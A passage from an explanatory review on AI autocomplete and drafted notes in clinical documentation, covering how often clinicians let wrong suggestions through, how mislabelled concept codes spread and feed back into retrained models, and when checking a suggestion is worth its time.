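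Participants found it harder to reject suggestions for text that needed no code. In the group with extra mistakes, the software had highlighted such text, including the word "sister" and a fragment running across two sentences. The group's five participants kept a third of these suggestions on average. Nobody in the other groups marked any of the examples the paper describes, so participants got the idea of coding them from the software.

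The pre-filled codes saved little time. When a code was right, people took a median of 5 seconds instead of 7, but a wrong one took them about 5 seconds longer than starting from scratch. For 100 codes with 85 right and 15 wrong, people would save 170 seconds and lose 75, a gain of about one second per code. The people who gained the most time also tended to make the most errors, and some accepted codes in under a second.

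### Errors that survive editing

The participants in that experiment were not treating real patients, and Levy and colleagues suggest that real consequences might have made them more careful. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that tested this in live care, though with whole drafts. A paediatric emergency department randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents that staff assembled from templates as usual or to documents drafted by a language model. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had documents drafted by the model.

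Yesil reports that doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. They therefore left in 18% of the unsupported additions and 73% of the wrong expansions. With so few errors, the true rate for wrong expansions could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Several errors may also have come from the same doctor. Even so, the difference between the two rates is too large to put down to chance alone.

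A doctor who saw a child an hour ago will probably notice if the draft adds a symptom that nobody mentioned. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it appears where the doctor expects text, sounds medical, and replaces the original abbreviation, which might have prompted a second thought. For example, if a draft turned "h/o MS" into "history of mitral stenosis", the sentence would look complete even if the expansion was wrong.

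The assessors judged no discrepancy in the 117 final records to be seriously consequential. Only 58 of those records began as drafts, so by the rule of three, the true share of such records with a seriously consequential error could still be as high as 5%. The drafts also did not change how well families understood the child's care.

Doctors did worse in a simulation of another kind of whole-draft tool, which writes replies to patients' messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports on this experiment, which Biro and colleagues published in 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages with drafted replies and put a significant error in four of the drafts. One draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis,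 a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 65% of them missed each error, and only one doctor addressed all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least 20% must have edited each one and still left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

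Nobody answered the same messages without a draft, so the experiment can't show how many errors the drafts caused. Some doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis on their own. But the drafts didn't help them see it, and a calm, complete reply about stomach viruses gives a busy doctor little reason to read the parent's message closely.

Most of the 18 drafts were fine, and the researchers suspect that this made the doctors less careful. If they are right, a more accurate tool could have a higher pass-through rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool makes 10 errors in 100 notes and doctors miss 3 of them. If a new version makes only 2 errors but doctors have stopped looking and miss both, the notes are still safer, but the doctors' review no longer catches any errors. If a safety case relies on both a low error rate and careful review, the first may therefore weaken the second.

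### What nobody adds

The most worrying result in the labelling experiment is that people with pre-filled codes found fewer of the phrases that the software had left uncoded, a median of 58% compared with 74% for people without pre-filled codes. The software had coded only text that matched the vocabulary exactly, so participants had to find the less obvious phrases themselves.

Only three people worked without pre-filled codes, so that comparison is weak evidence. Levy and colleagues also compared people with their own earlier work, which gives stronger evidence. Between the two stages, the three who never had pre-filled codes improved by an average of 4 percentage points, so the second set of notes may have been slightly easier. Those who had pre-filled codes dropped by 12 points, and only one of them improved.

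The losses were greatest for compound terms. Everyone without pre-filled codes labelled "decompensated CHF", meaning heart failure that has recently got worse, but only half of those with pre-filled codes did. When the software has already coded part of a phrase, people may well move on without checking whether the whole phrase means something more. The difference between heart failure and worsening heart failure in a patient's record can determine whether she is sent home.

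The participants were unaware of this. In the exit survey, all of them said that the pre-filled codes had made it easier to find the remaining phrases. One reported double-checking for parts that the software had missed, but the share of less obvious phrases this person found had fallen from 63% to 37%. If a hospital asks its doctors whether they still check for missing information, they will probably say that they do, even if they are finding less of it.

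Despite these losses, people given pre-filled codes got slightly more codes right in total, because people working from scratch overlooked some of the easy phrases. Whether this gain outweighs the losses depends on which phrases matter. The software reliably supplied codes for common conditions, which are often in the record already, and people then paid less attention to the unusual ones.

Software that drafts whole notes leaves out much more than labelling software does. Kornblith reports that 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits omitted clinically relevant information, mostly from the history and the physical examination. GPT-4 is now an old model, but in the Stanford pilot, which used a model from 2025, physicians still reported omissions in a quarter of the drafts they commented on. According to TechTarget, the missing material included plans for stable long-term conditions and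 the physicians' doubts about a diagnosis.

Physicians in the Stanford pilot could identify these omissions during review, which somewhat reassured the researchers. But the researchers knew about the omissions only from the physicians' own comments, so they could not count any that nobody noticed. The pilot therefore doesn't show what share of omissions physicians catch.

Some information left out of AI-written notes is hard to recover later. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (2026), a study of online discussions among clinicians, describes a post by someone working in inpatient rehabilitation who had received an AI-written discharge summary from another hospital. The summary listed the drugs the hospital had started but did not explain why it had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers, or say whether the patient had had a seizure. The drug record already showed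 what the patient had been given, so the reader needed the summary to give the reasons. The doctor who signed it was best placed to notice that they were missing. A single post can't establish how common such omissions are.

Editing recovers some of what a draft leaves out. In *CARE*, three clinicians each reviewed 25 medical summaries, some of them with software that pointed out possible omissions. In an automated comparison of 70 edited summaries, editing cut the omission rate by about 12 percentage points, with or without the software. One of the three clinicians rewrote most of the summaries from scratch, which is thorough but removes most of the benefit of having a draft.

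### How closely clinicians check

Experiments measure how people check suggestions over a few hours, when they know they are being studied. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) instead asked staff at a large Romanian hospital about their ordinary habits. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used a general-purpose AI tool for documentation at least once a week. Nearly all of them used ChatGPT, mostly for referral letters and discharge documents. The results therefore describe people who had chosen on their own initiative to rely on such tools.

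On average, these users said they checked 70% of the output line by line before putting it in the record. That figure is probably too high, since people in the labelling experiment misjudged their own thoroughness. Almost two-thirds of the users had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

People who trusted the tools more also checked less of the output, although the correlation was weak (−0.31, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Trust may make people check less, or people who check less may find fewer errors and so have less reason to lose their trust. The second possibility is more troubling, because those users would never learn that they were wrong. About three-quarters of both users and non-users worried about factual errors.

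Other evidence suggests that clinicians are choosier in live use than in the message simulation, where each faulty draft was sent unchanged by more than a third of the doctors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes several studies of drafted replies in live use, and in three of them clinicians used only 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In one, by Afshar and colleagues, just 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing.

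Part of the gap probably comes from the simulation, which showed doctors a draft every time and involved no real patients. But a low rate of use doesn't show that clinicians check the facts in the drafts they keep, because they can reject a draft for being long-winded or having the wrong tone. If both of Afshar and colleagues' figures are shares of all drafts, clinicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used nearly unchanged.

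Research on diagnosis finds that doctors can trust a model too much or too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which people read medical images much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another trial, a model's wrong advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy, which suggests that a training course may not be enough for hospitals that plan to rely on one. Yet in a randomised trial of harder diagnostic cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access must have passed over much correct advice. Sánchez considers the evidence of harm limited because it comes from single studies or weak designs.

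Telling clinicians to trust a tool less would therefore lead them to reject more wrong suggestions, but probably more correct ones too.

### Does a short suggestion keep the writer in control?

Much of this evidence comes from whole drafts and may apply less to short suggestions. With autocomplete, the doctor has already started the sentence, has only a dozen words to read, and can reject the suggestion by continuing to type. An error in a draft stays in the document unless the doctor removes it.

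The labelling experiment gives this reply some support. In the first stage, the list appeared only after a participant had highlighted a phrase, so the person had already decided that something there needed a code. The intact list saved time in this stage without making people less accurate, and Levy and colleagues saw little risk in offering one. People lost initiative in the second stage, when the software picked out the phrases for them.

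Term autocomplete is closer to the first stage, because a doctor who types "mul" already has a disease in mind. Inline continuation is harder to classify because the doctor chooses to start the sentence, but the software may supply a finding the doctor wasn't about to write, such as the metallic foreign body in the Freiburg example.

How much control clinicians have over what they write depends on what they had decided before the suggestion appeared. A doctor who has just agreed to see a patient again in two weeks will very likely notice if autocomplete suggests six months. A junior doctor who isn't sure when the patient should return may treat the same suggestion as advice. Inexperienced doctors have the most to gain from such suggestions but are the least able to tell when one is wrong.

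A single grey continuation also gives no sign of the alternatives. Levy and colleagues think their participants kept searching partly because the vocabulary was so large that the list could obviously show only a small part of it. They also mention earlier research in which translators said they had adopted a machine's phrasing even when it wasn't their usual style. A change of style is harmless in a clinical note, but a doctor who adopts a stock phrase such as "Continue. Monitor response." may leave out details that their own wording would have included.

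The Freiburg trial and the chest X-ray experiment counted how many suggestions people accepted, but neither planted wrong ones, so their acceptance rates can't show whether people were checking the suggestions. One Freiburg doctor accepted every suggestion. That doctor may have seen only good ones or may have stopped reading them.

Researchers could test this directly by showing doctors the same fictional patients and the same false fact in different forms: as an item in a list of suggestions, as grey text continuing what the doctor has typed, and as a sentence in a finished draft. Doctors would already know the right answer for some patients and have to look it up in the record for others. The researchers would then count how often the false fact reached the signed note. They would also need to count how often doctors left out an important detail that the tool never suggested, because a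 doctor can reject every false suggestion and still stop writing when the grey text stops.

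## What automatic labels do to the record and its later uses

The editor attaches labels, which are concept codes, to words in a note. Once a doctor signs the note, colleagues read the words, but other software may use only the labels. A wrong label can be harder to notice than a wrong word because the code doesn't appear in the sentence. It can also spread further, because software can copy it into other sections of the note, use it to look up old records, and train the next version of the autocomplete model on it.

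### Two routes to a label

In MedKnowts, each line on the list stands for one concept, so a term that the user picks has exactly one code. The editor inserts the term as a block that the user can move, copy or delete but can't edit. This is a useful protection, because if users could edit "type 2 diabetes" to read "type 1 diabetes", the old code might stay attached to the new words.

MedKnowts labels typed or pasted text by matching it against its vocabulary. Early prototypes labelled only terms chosen from the autocomplete list, and Murray and colleagues found that users disliked this. Some scribes went back and re-entered terms through autocomplete, either because they thought the missing label was an error or because they wanted the software to use the term in later sections. With matching, scribes don't have to do this, but a matched label can have several possible codes until someone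 clicks on it and chooses one.

In the 2020 version of the Boston tool, the doctor had to confirm these labels. MedKnowts adds them automatically, so a label can enter the record without anyone looking at it.

The display shows only some ambiguities. A term's block is grey if its possible meanings belong to different types, such as a laboratory test and a procedure. But both diseases that "MS" can stand for are conditions, so "MS" would have the same colour and dotted border as "hypertension" typed in full.

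### Small words that change a label

During the live evaluation, MedKnowts sometimes labelled the ordinary word "as" as a disease. The paper calls the disease "atrial stenosis", presumably a slip for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve that doctors abbreviate to AS. No doctor would misread "as before", but a program that counts codes would count the patient as having valve disease. Murray and colleagues suggest having the software ignore such words. That would prevent the false labels, but a doctor who typed "as" to mean the valve disease would then get no label.

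Negation is a more common problem, because doctors often name a symptom to rule it out. In the first MedKnowts prototypes, users double-clicked a term to mark it as absent, or picked a version that began with "no". Users disliked having to write "no A, no B, no C" instead of "no A, B, or C", so the team switched to a rule based on the surrounding words.

Gopinath and colleagues published the rule for the 2020 tool. It goes through the text one word at a time:

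1. Any of six words ("no", "not", "denies", "without", "non" and "lack") starts a negated stretch.
2. The software marks every medical term in that stretch as absent.
3. The stretch ends at a full stop or semicolon, at another negation word, or at a listed word such as "but", "and", "has" or "reports".

The rule handles "No fever, nausea, or chills" correctly. "No" starts the stretch, and neither the commas nor "or" ends it, so the software marks all three symptoms as absent. But in "Denies fever and chills", the stretch ends at "and", so the software records that the patient has chills.

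Taking "and" off the list would correct the error in that sentence but cause errors in others. In "No fever and productive cough for a week", the negation should stop at "and" because the patient does have a cough. The two sentences have the same structure, so only their meaning shows where the negation ends.

The rule can also mark real symptoms as absent. In "No fever, cough for three days", it extends the negation past the comma to the cough. It also marks the cough as absent in "non productive cough", though not in "nonproductive cough", because it treats the separate word "non" as the start of a negation. MedKnowts uses a modified version of the method, which may handle these sentences better. It also underlines negated terms, so a user who looks can see how the software has labelled them.

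None of the six words expresses doubt, so the published rule would give "possible pneumonia" the same label as "pneumonia", even though the doctor may be about to rule it out.

A relative's illness causes a different error, because the label for "diabetes in mother" doesn't include whose diabetes it is.

Labels also lose detail. "Left lower abdominal pain" gives a doctor more information than "abdominal pain", but a vocabulary can't contain every combination of place, severity and timing. So when MedKnowts copies a term into another section, it uses a simple rule to include the descriptive words before the term. This keeps "left lower", but presumably not a detail that comes afterwards, as in "abdominal pain, worse on the left".

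### How a wrong label spreads

A wrong label can first spread within the same note. When the user opens the review of systems, MedKnowts fills in a template covering ten body systems, mostly with negative statements such as "no cough". It then adds each symptom already labelled in the note to the appropriate line. If the software has misread "denies fever and chills" and labelled chills as present, the review of systems will contradict the history.

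Gopinath and colleagues propose similar copying for conditions, from the history into the past medical history. If a doctor writes that the patient's mother has diabetes, the copying could leave out "mother" and add diabetes to the patient's own list of past conditions. This error could lead to the same kind of mistaken invitation that the London man without diabetes received.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that automatically filled text can contain errors, but point out that doctors already have to check the standard text that hospitals put in such sections. This is true, but that check is not reassuring, because Berdahl and colleagues could not confirm many of the body systems listed in emergency notes.

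Labels also bring up history cards beside the note. A card for a condition shows related medications, vital signs and procedures, along with passages from old notes that mention the condition or something closely linked to it. MedKnowts automatically showed scribes 3,614 cards, including 53 hypertension cards that appeared when scribes typed "htn". If a term is ambiguous, MedKnowts doesn't show a card until the user chooses a meaning.

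Suppose a doctor picks mitral stenosis by mistake for the woman with multiple sclerosis. The card might be nearly empty, which would be a useful warning. But if the search for old passages also matches abbreviations, it could find notes in which "MS" means multiple sclerosis and show them under "mitral stenosis". A doctor who reads about a neurology appointment will probably see the mistake, but one who only glances at the card may take the passages as support for the diagnosis. Cards can also affect what people write. One scribe said that seeing a condition's medications on a card prompted them to document those medications.

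The label may then be copied into other systems, depending on which ones the hospital connects. One likely destination is the problem list, a summary of the patient's conditions. Gopinath and colleagues note that doctors maintain these lists poorly and inconsistently, so a hospital has good reason to want software that suggests diagnosis codes, such as MiADE. A wrong entry there could do more harm than the same error in an old note, because later doctors are more likely to see it.

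### Billing, alerts and research

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, requires the medical record to support each service a hospital bills for. This protects against bills with no basis in the record, but not against errors in the record itself. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* summarises a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, who examined 50 notes drafted with AI and found one that described procedures that had not taken place. Checking a bill for those procedures against the note would not have revealed the error.

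Lost detail can affect billing too. In *A prebill control plane for record integrity* (2026), Smith and Judeh describe an invented patient with a blood clot in her lung. Her full record includes low oxygen, a fast pulse and a recent long flight, but an AI-written summary mentions only the diagnosis and that she started a blood thinner. Software that chooses which records staff should review before billing might then skip hers. A code alone would lose even more, because it can identify the clot without showing how ill she was.

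Smith and Judeh recommend checking records just before the hospital sends the bill, when staff can still compare a doubtful statement with its source. They report no data on how often such checks would find an error, and they list a company, Accuity, among their affiliations. The checks might also miss the confusion over "MS", because a reviewer who sees a code for mitral stenosis beside "h/o MS" has no obvious reason to question it.

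A wrong label can cause two errors in software that gives doctors alerts and reminders. For the woman with multiple sclerosis, the software might suggest a heart scan she doesn't need and fail to warn about a drug unsuitable for people with her disease. The second error is harder to notice because nothing appears on the screen.

Researchers use labels to find patients for clinical trials and to study how diseases develop. A small error rate for a common disease can badly distort the data on a rare one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital treats 600 patients with multiple sclerosis and 60 with mitral stenosis, and that 5% of the multiple sclerosis patients are mislabeled as having mitral stenosis. A study of multiple sclerosis would lose 30 of its 600 patients, which may hardly matter, but a study of mitral stenosis would include 90 patients, a third of whom don't have the disease.

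Collecting more notes wouldn't solve this. If the same abbreviation causes the same mistake at every visit, a database ten times as large will contain about ten times as many wrong labels.

### Seven corrections in a month

During the month-long evaluation of MedKnowts, users resolved ambiguous labels only seven times, and each time it was the physician rather than one of the four scribes.

Murray and colleagues suggest that this was partly because matched terms look and behave much like terms from the list. If the software colours an ambiguous term correctly and copies it properly into later sections, the scribe may have no reason to click on it. Two of the scribes also didn't know they could click on these terms.

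Both explanations are plausible. Training would help with the second, but the first is harder to fix because the scribe would do the work and later readers would get the benefit. The paper also gives no count of the ambiguous labels that appeared, so the seven corrections might be most of those needed or very few.

The low number weakens one of the paper's safety arguments. Murray and colleagues argue that incorrect labels are less of a risk in MedKnowts than in comparable systems because users can see what the software has recognised and choose the right meaning. The design is good, but it improves the labels only if people use it.

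### Are labels made during writing cleaner?

Gopinath and colleagues argue that autocomplete produces "clean" labels, meaning labels accurate enough for research and for training other software. They reason that whoever writes a note knows what an abbreviation in it means, while even an expert who reads it later may not be able to tell. Levy and colleagues reported in 2021 that existing software for labelling finished notes got only about half of the concepts in a note fully right, and those were mostly common ones.

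The argument is convincing for terms that doctors choose deliberately, but neither Boston paper tested it against hand-checked labels. Choosing from a list also introduces errors, as the drug mix-ups show.

The argument also applies to only some of the labels. In the 2020 test, the physician had chosen or confirmed every label. MedKnowts users chose a term from the list only 143 times in a month. Compared with the 3,614 cards, that suggests about one selection for every 25 recognised terms, though the comparison is rough because one term can bring up a card more than once and symptoms have no cards. Still, most MedKnowts labels almost certainly came from matching, the same basic method that software uses on finished notes.

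Matching during writing has one advantage, which is that the author is still there to correct mistakes. To find out how much this helps, researchers could show doctors a sample of their own labels at the end of a shift and ask what they had meant. They could then compare error rates for selected terms, matched terms and labels that other software assigned to finished notes.

For now, it seems reasonable to trust selected labels more than matched ones, but a database can't be called clean if it mixes the two without recording which is which.

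### When labels train the next model

Gopinath and colleagues hope to use the collected labels to build better models. The model that ranks past conditions learns from what doctors wrote, so if a doctor accepts "mitral stenosis" by mistake, the next model learns from it as a correct suggestion. Levy and colleagues warn that such feedback could make models more confident in their mistakes.

A simple formula shows how much this might matter:

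L(next) = (1 − s)h + s·m·(e + L)

L is the share of wrong labels in the notes that train the current model, and L(next) is the share in the notes that doctors write while using it. The other terms are:

- s, the share of labels that come from suggestions
- h, the error rate for labels that people enter without a suggestion
- m, the pass-through rate for wrong suggestions
- e, the rate at which the model would make mistakes even if it had learned from perfect labels

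The first part of the formula covers labels entered without a suggestion. The second part covers labels entered with one. There, the model makes its own errors, e, and repeats the errors it has learned, L, and people let through a share m of both.

Suppose 60% of labels come from suggestions, people make errors in 2% of the labels they enter themselves, and the model's own error rate is 5%. The notes that train the first model contain only human errors, so L starts at 2%. The table shows the share of wrong labels when people accept 70% of wrong suggestions and when they accept 20%.

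| Notes written with | m = 0.7 | m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| First model | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Second model | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Third model | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Level at which errors settle | 5.0% | 1.6% |

The last row comes from setting L(next) equal to L, which gives L = [(1 − s)h + s·m·e] / (1 − s·m). With m = 0.7, L is 0.029/0.58, or 5%. With m = 0.2, it is 0.014/0.88, or about 1.6%.

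With careful checking, then, the tool would produce better labels than people working alone. The two are equally good when the pass-through rate, m, equals h/(h + e). With these figures that is about 29%, whatever share of labels comes from suggestions. The median participant in the labelling experiment had a rate below this, at 17%. The rate for wrongly expanded abbreviations in the paediatric emergency trial was above it, at 73%, though those abbreviations were in whole drafts.

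Without feedback, a pass-through rate of 70% would give an error rate of 2.9%. Feedback adds 2.1 percentage points at that pass-through rate, compared with about 0.2 points at a rate of 20%.

The formula behind these results assumes that each new model learns only from notes written with the previous one. Keeping older notes in the training data would weaken the feedback. The formula also assumes that the model repeats every error it has learned. A model may ignore a slip that one doctor made once, but it will probably learn a mistake that appears in thousands of notes, such as reading the word "as" as a disease.

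The formula also keeps the other rates fixed. In practice, people may check less as a tool improves, which would raise m, and accept more suggestions, which would raise s. If s rose to 0.9 while m stayed at 0.7, errors would settle at about 9%. In MedKnowts, h would also have to include matching mistakes, and 2% may be too low for that. The formula counts all wrong labels equally and leaves out missing ones.

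### Simulations of feedback in hospitals

Researchers have studied feedback mainly in models that predict what will happen to patients. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated it with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at the Boston hospital where doctors later tried the autocomplete tools. The models predicted which patients would die. If a model wrongly predicted a death and the clinician trusted it, the simulated patient received palliative care instead of treatment and died. The record then appeared to confirm the prediction and was used to train the next model.

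When simulated clinicians always trusted the model, the share of survivors it wrongly predicted would die rose from 20% as the researchers kept updating the model. These false alarms increased more slowly when the clinicians sometimes relied on their own judgement. In one experiment, a standard score for how well a model ranks patients by risk stayed stable while false alarms increased. The scores for autocomplete also measure ranking, so a hospital that looked only at them could miss a similar problem.

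Complete trust means s = 1 and m = 1 in the formula. Errors then keep accumulating, because each new model adds its own mistakes to all the earlier ones. Real autocomplete is less extreme, since doctors type many terms themselves and reject some suggestions. Someone can also find and correct a wrong label, unlike a death, because the woman still has multiple sclerosis whatever the record contains.

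A follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), compared two ways of reducing the errors that reach the training data. Correcting half of a model's errors at random limited the damage better than adjusting the model to make half as many. The formula gives a similar result. In the case with 5% wrong labels, halving the pass-through rate lowers that level to 2.3%, while halving the model's own error rate lowers it only to 3.2%. Halving the pass-through rate has the larger effect because better checking stops learned errors as well as new ones.

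The follow-up also tested three software methods for finding the corrupted labels afterwards. On income and credit data, errors introduced by a model were harder to detect than random ones, and on the credit data none of the methods did better than chance. Frequent updates did little extra harm when the researchers kept the original training data, but did more when they gradually replaced it with new data.

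Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the use of predictive models in 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems (*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, 2023). They set a model to detect 90% of deaths and retrained it once on data from patients whose care it had influenced. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly identified, fell by 9% to 39%.

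The cause was different from the one in the Boston simulation. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that a useful warning can save a patient, whose record then shows every sign of danger followed by survival. The next model learns from such records to underestimate the danger of those signs. Autocomplete doesn't change outcomes in this direct way, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to how fast its labels would get worse. But the study shows that retraining an ageing model on recent data, the usual remedy, can make it worse even when nobody has recorded anything false.

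### Models that learn from machine-written notes

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models learn from clinical text that other models wrote. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on real radiology reports and had it write new ones. They then trained a fresh copy only on those reports and repeated the process. By the fourth round of machine-written reports, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample they analysed.

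A larger and more recent model, Qwen3-8B, behaved differently on eye-clinic notes. Its vocabulary more than tripled, but many of the added words were irrelevant, and terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common. A hospital that measured variety by counting distinct words would have wrongly concluded that the notes were improving.

This experiment is a worst case because no clinician corrected the text between rounds and no real reports entered the training data after the first. He and colleagues found that mixing in real data and filtering out poor text largely preserved the variety, while producing more machine-written text did not. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* reports a similar result from Kazdan and colleagues (2025), whose models deteriorated when generated data replaced real data but could remain stable when it was added to real data.

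Inline continuation is closer to this experiment than term autocomplete, because doctors accept whole phrases of machine text. If the Freiburg clinic trained its next model on recent letters, some of the training sentences would come from the current model. Senior physicians review those letters, which should remove many errors, but they have little reason to send a letter back for wording that is too ordinary.

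A term list can also make records less varied without adding false statements. Suppose a rare form of a disease appeared 60 times in a hospital's notes before it introduced autocomplete, just above the Boston vocabulary's minimum of 50. If one doctor in five then chose the more common general term because it was higher on the list, the rare form would appear only 48 times in a similar set of new notes. A new vocabulary built from those notes would leave it out, and doctors could no longer choose it from the list.

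Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when a model has influenced a patient's care. For autocomplete, this could mean storing with each label whether the doctor selected it, the software matched it, or the doctor confirmed the software's match. MedKnowts already shows part of this distinction with its dotted borders. A hospital that kept this information could give selected and matched labels different weights in training, or leave out accepted suggestions.

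Leaving automatic labels out of the training data can remove examples that the next model needs. In the 2020 simulation by Adam and colleagues, the most effective practical remedy was to discard every new case in which the model had predicted death, but the remaining data then contained few deaths to learn from. If a hospital discarded every accepted suggestion, the next autocomplete model would learn mostly from terms that the current one had failed to offer.

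## How much checking a suggestion needs

A doctor can keep a wrong suggestion out of the record by checking it before signing, but checking reduces the time the tool saves. Completing a term with the Boston tool saves about 1.9 seconds of typing, so a two-second check cancels the saving. Hospitals therefore have to decide which suggestions doctors should check and how thoroughly.

### What review removes

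The most detailed measurements come from dictation, where hospitals have long paid people to correct machine-produced text. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) covers 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated at two US health systems in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers compared all three versions with their own transcript of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could change how someone understood the note, and so affect care, billing or a lawsuit.

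| Version of the note | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 8,161 | 468 | 64% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 15% |
| Signed by the physician | 328 | 21 | 8% |

The transcriptionists removed 94% of the errors. The physicians then removed 29% of those that remained, including about half of the clinically significant ones. Transcriptionists correct text for a living and could check it against the recording, while the physicians relied on memory, and half of the notes waited 23 hours or more for a signature. Sixteen signed notes still contained the marks that transcriptionists leave for words they can't make out, so the physicians who signed them had probably barely read them. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

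These rates probably overstate how well review would catch errors in autocomplete. Speech recognition often produces obvious nonsense, such as "driving an Academy" for "driving a Camry", whereas a language model's errors usually read well. Still, the signed notes had only 0.3 errors per 100 words, compared with 0.45 in typed notes that the same group had studied earlier, so machine text can have about as few errors as typed text if a hospital pays for two rounds of review.

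Editing looks less effective in newer studies of tools that draft whole notes. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first manually and then by editing the assistant's draft. Independent physicians, who didn't know which version they were reading, rated correctness at 4.20 out of 5 for the manually written notes, 4.45 for the unedited drafts and 4.38 for the edited ones. The small drop after editing disappeared when the researchers counted only each rater's first rating of a case, but editing clearly didn't raise the average.

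The worst error was in a draft that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed them, but the least experienced left them in. Median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds by hand to 32 seconds with the drafts, although the physicians had written up the same cases about an hour earlier, which must have helped.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 pilot of an ambient scribe in California. Physicians rated 356 drafts and found an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3% of them. In a separate sample of 960 notes, physicians had left 14.9% unedited. If they were as likely to leave a draft unedited when it contained such an error, about 8 in 1,000 notes would keep a serious error. The true figure could be lower, because a dangerous error gives physicians a reason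 to edit, or higher, because physicians can edit the wording and miss the error.

Carefully editing a whole draft is slow. *For the record*, a review by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), reports a figure of 4.5 minutes per note in simulation. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and needless detail in drafted replies to patients can add to doctors' editing work.

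### The price of a check

The trade-off between time and errors can be calculated for a single autocompleted term. Suppose a suggestion saves 1.9 seconds of typing and takes 1 second to read, and 2% of the suggestions a doctor accepts are wrong. Suppose also that 70% of the wrong ones stay in the note without a deliberate check, that a 2-second check reduces this to 20%, and that a doctor typing the term unaided gets it wrong 1% of the time.

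Only the 1.9-second figure is based on data from the tool, specifically the keystrokes counted in Boston. The 70% figure is close to the share of wrongly expanded abbreviations that doctors missed in the paediatric emergency trial, but the effect of a 2-second check is a guess.

| Method | Time compared with typing | Wrong terms left in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the term | – | 1.0% |
| Suggestion, no check | 0.9 seconds faster | 1.4% |
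| Suggestion, 2-second check | 1.1 seconds slower | 0.4% |

A doctor who sees 35 patients a day and accepts 4.4 terms per note, as in the Boston test, would accept 154 terms a day. Typing those terms would leave 1.5 wrong ones in the notes. Accepting them without checks would save 2.3 minutes but leave about 2.2 wrong terms. Accepting them with checks would take 2.8 minutes longer than typing and leave 0.6 wrong terms.

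Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on what a missed error costs. Checking 100 suggestions takes 200 seconds and, on these figures, catches one error that would otherwise have stayed in the note. The check therefore pays when a missed error costs more than 200 seconds of work or its equivalent in harm. In general, it pays when

H > c / [w × (m₀ − m₁)]

where H is the average cost of a missed error in seconds, c is the time the check takes, w is the share of accepted suggestions that are wrong, and m₀ and m₁ are the pass-through rates without and with the check.

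Measuring harm to a patient in seconds is crude, but 200 seconds is a low threshold. A colleague who has to open old notes to find out which disease "MS" stands for could easily spend that long. The threshold applies to the average time lost per wrong diagnosis, so rare disasters count too. If 99 wrong diagnoses in 100 have no effect and the other causes ten hours of extra work, the average is 360 seconds and the check is worthwhile.

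With these numbers, typing is never the best of the three methods, but it comes close. When a missed error is counted as exactly 200 lost seconds, both ways of using the suggestion take the equivalent of 1.9 seconds per term, and typing takes 2.0. If reading a suggestion took 1.2 seconds instead of 1, typing would be the best method for errors counted as between about 175 and 217 lost seconds.

The 200-second threshold also depends on the other assumptions. If 0.2% of accepted suggestions are wrong, it rises to 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. It also rises if checks take longer than they seem to. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) studied programmers using an autocomplete tool for code and found that they sometimes accepted a suggestion first and thought about it later. In those cases they spent a median of 6.5 seconds verifying it, much of that after accepting it, which a simple log would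 not record as checking time. Code is harder to check than a medical term, but if a check did take 6.5 seconds, the threshold would be 650 seconds.

### Checking by risk

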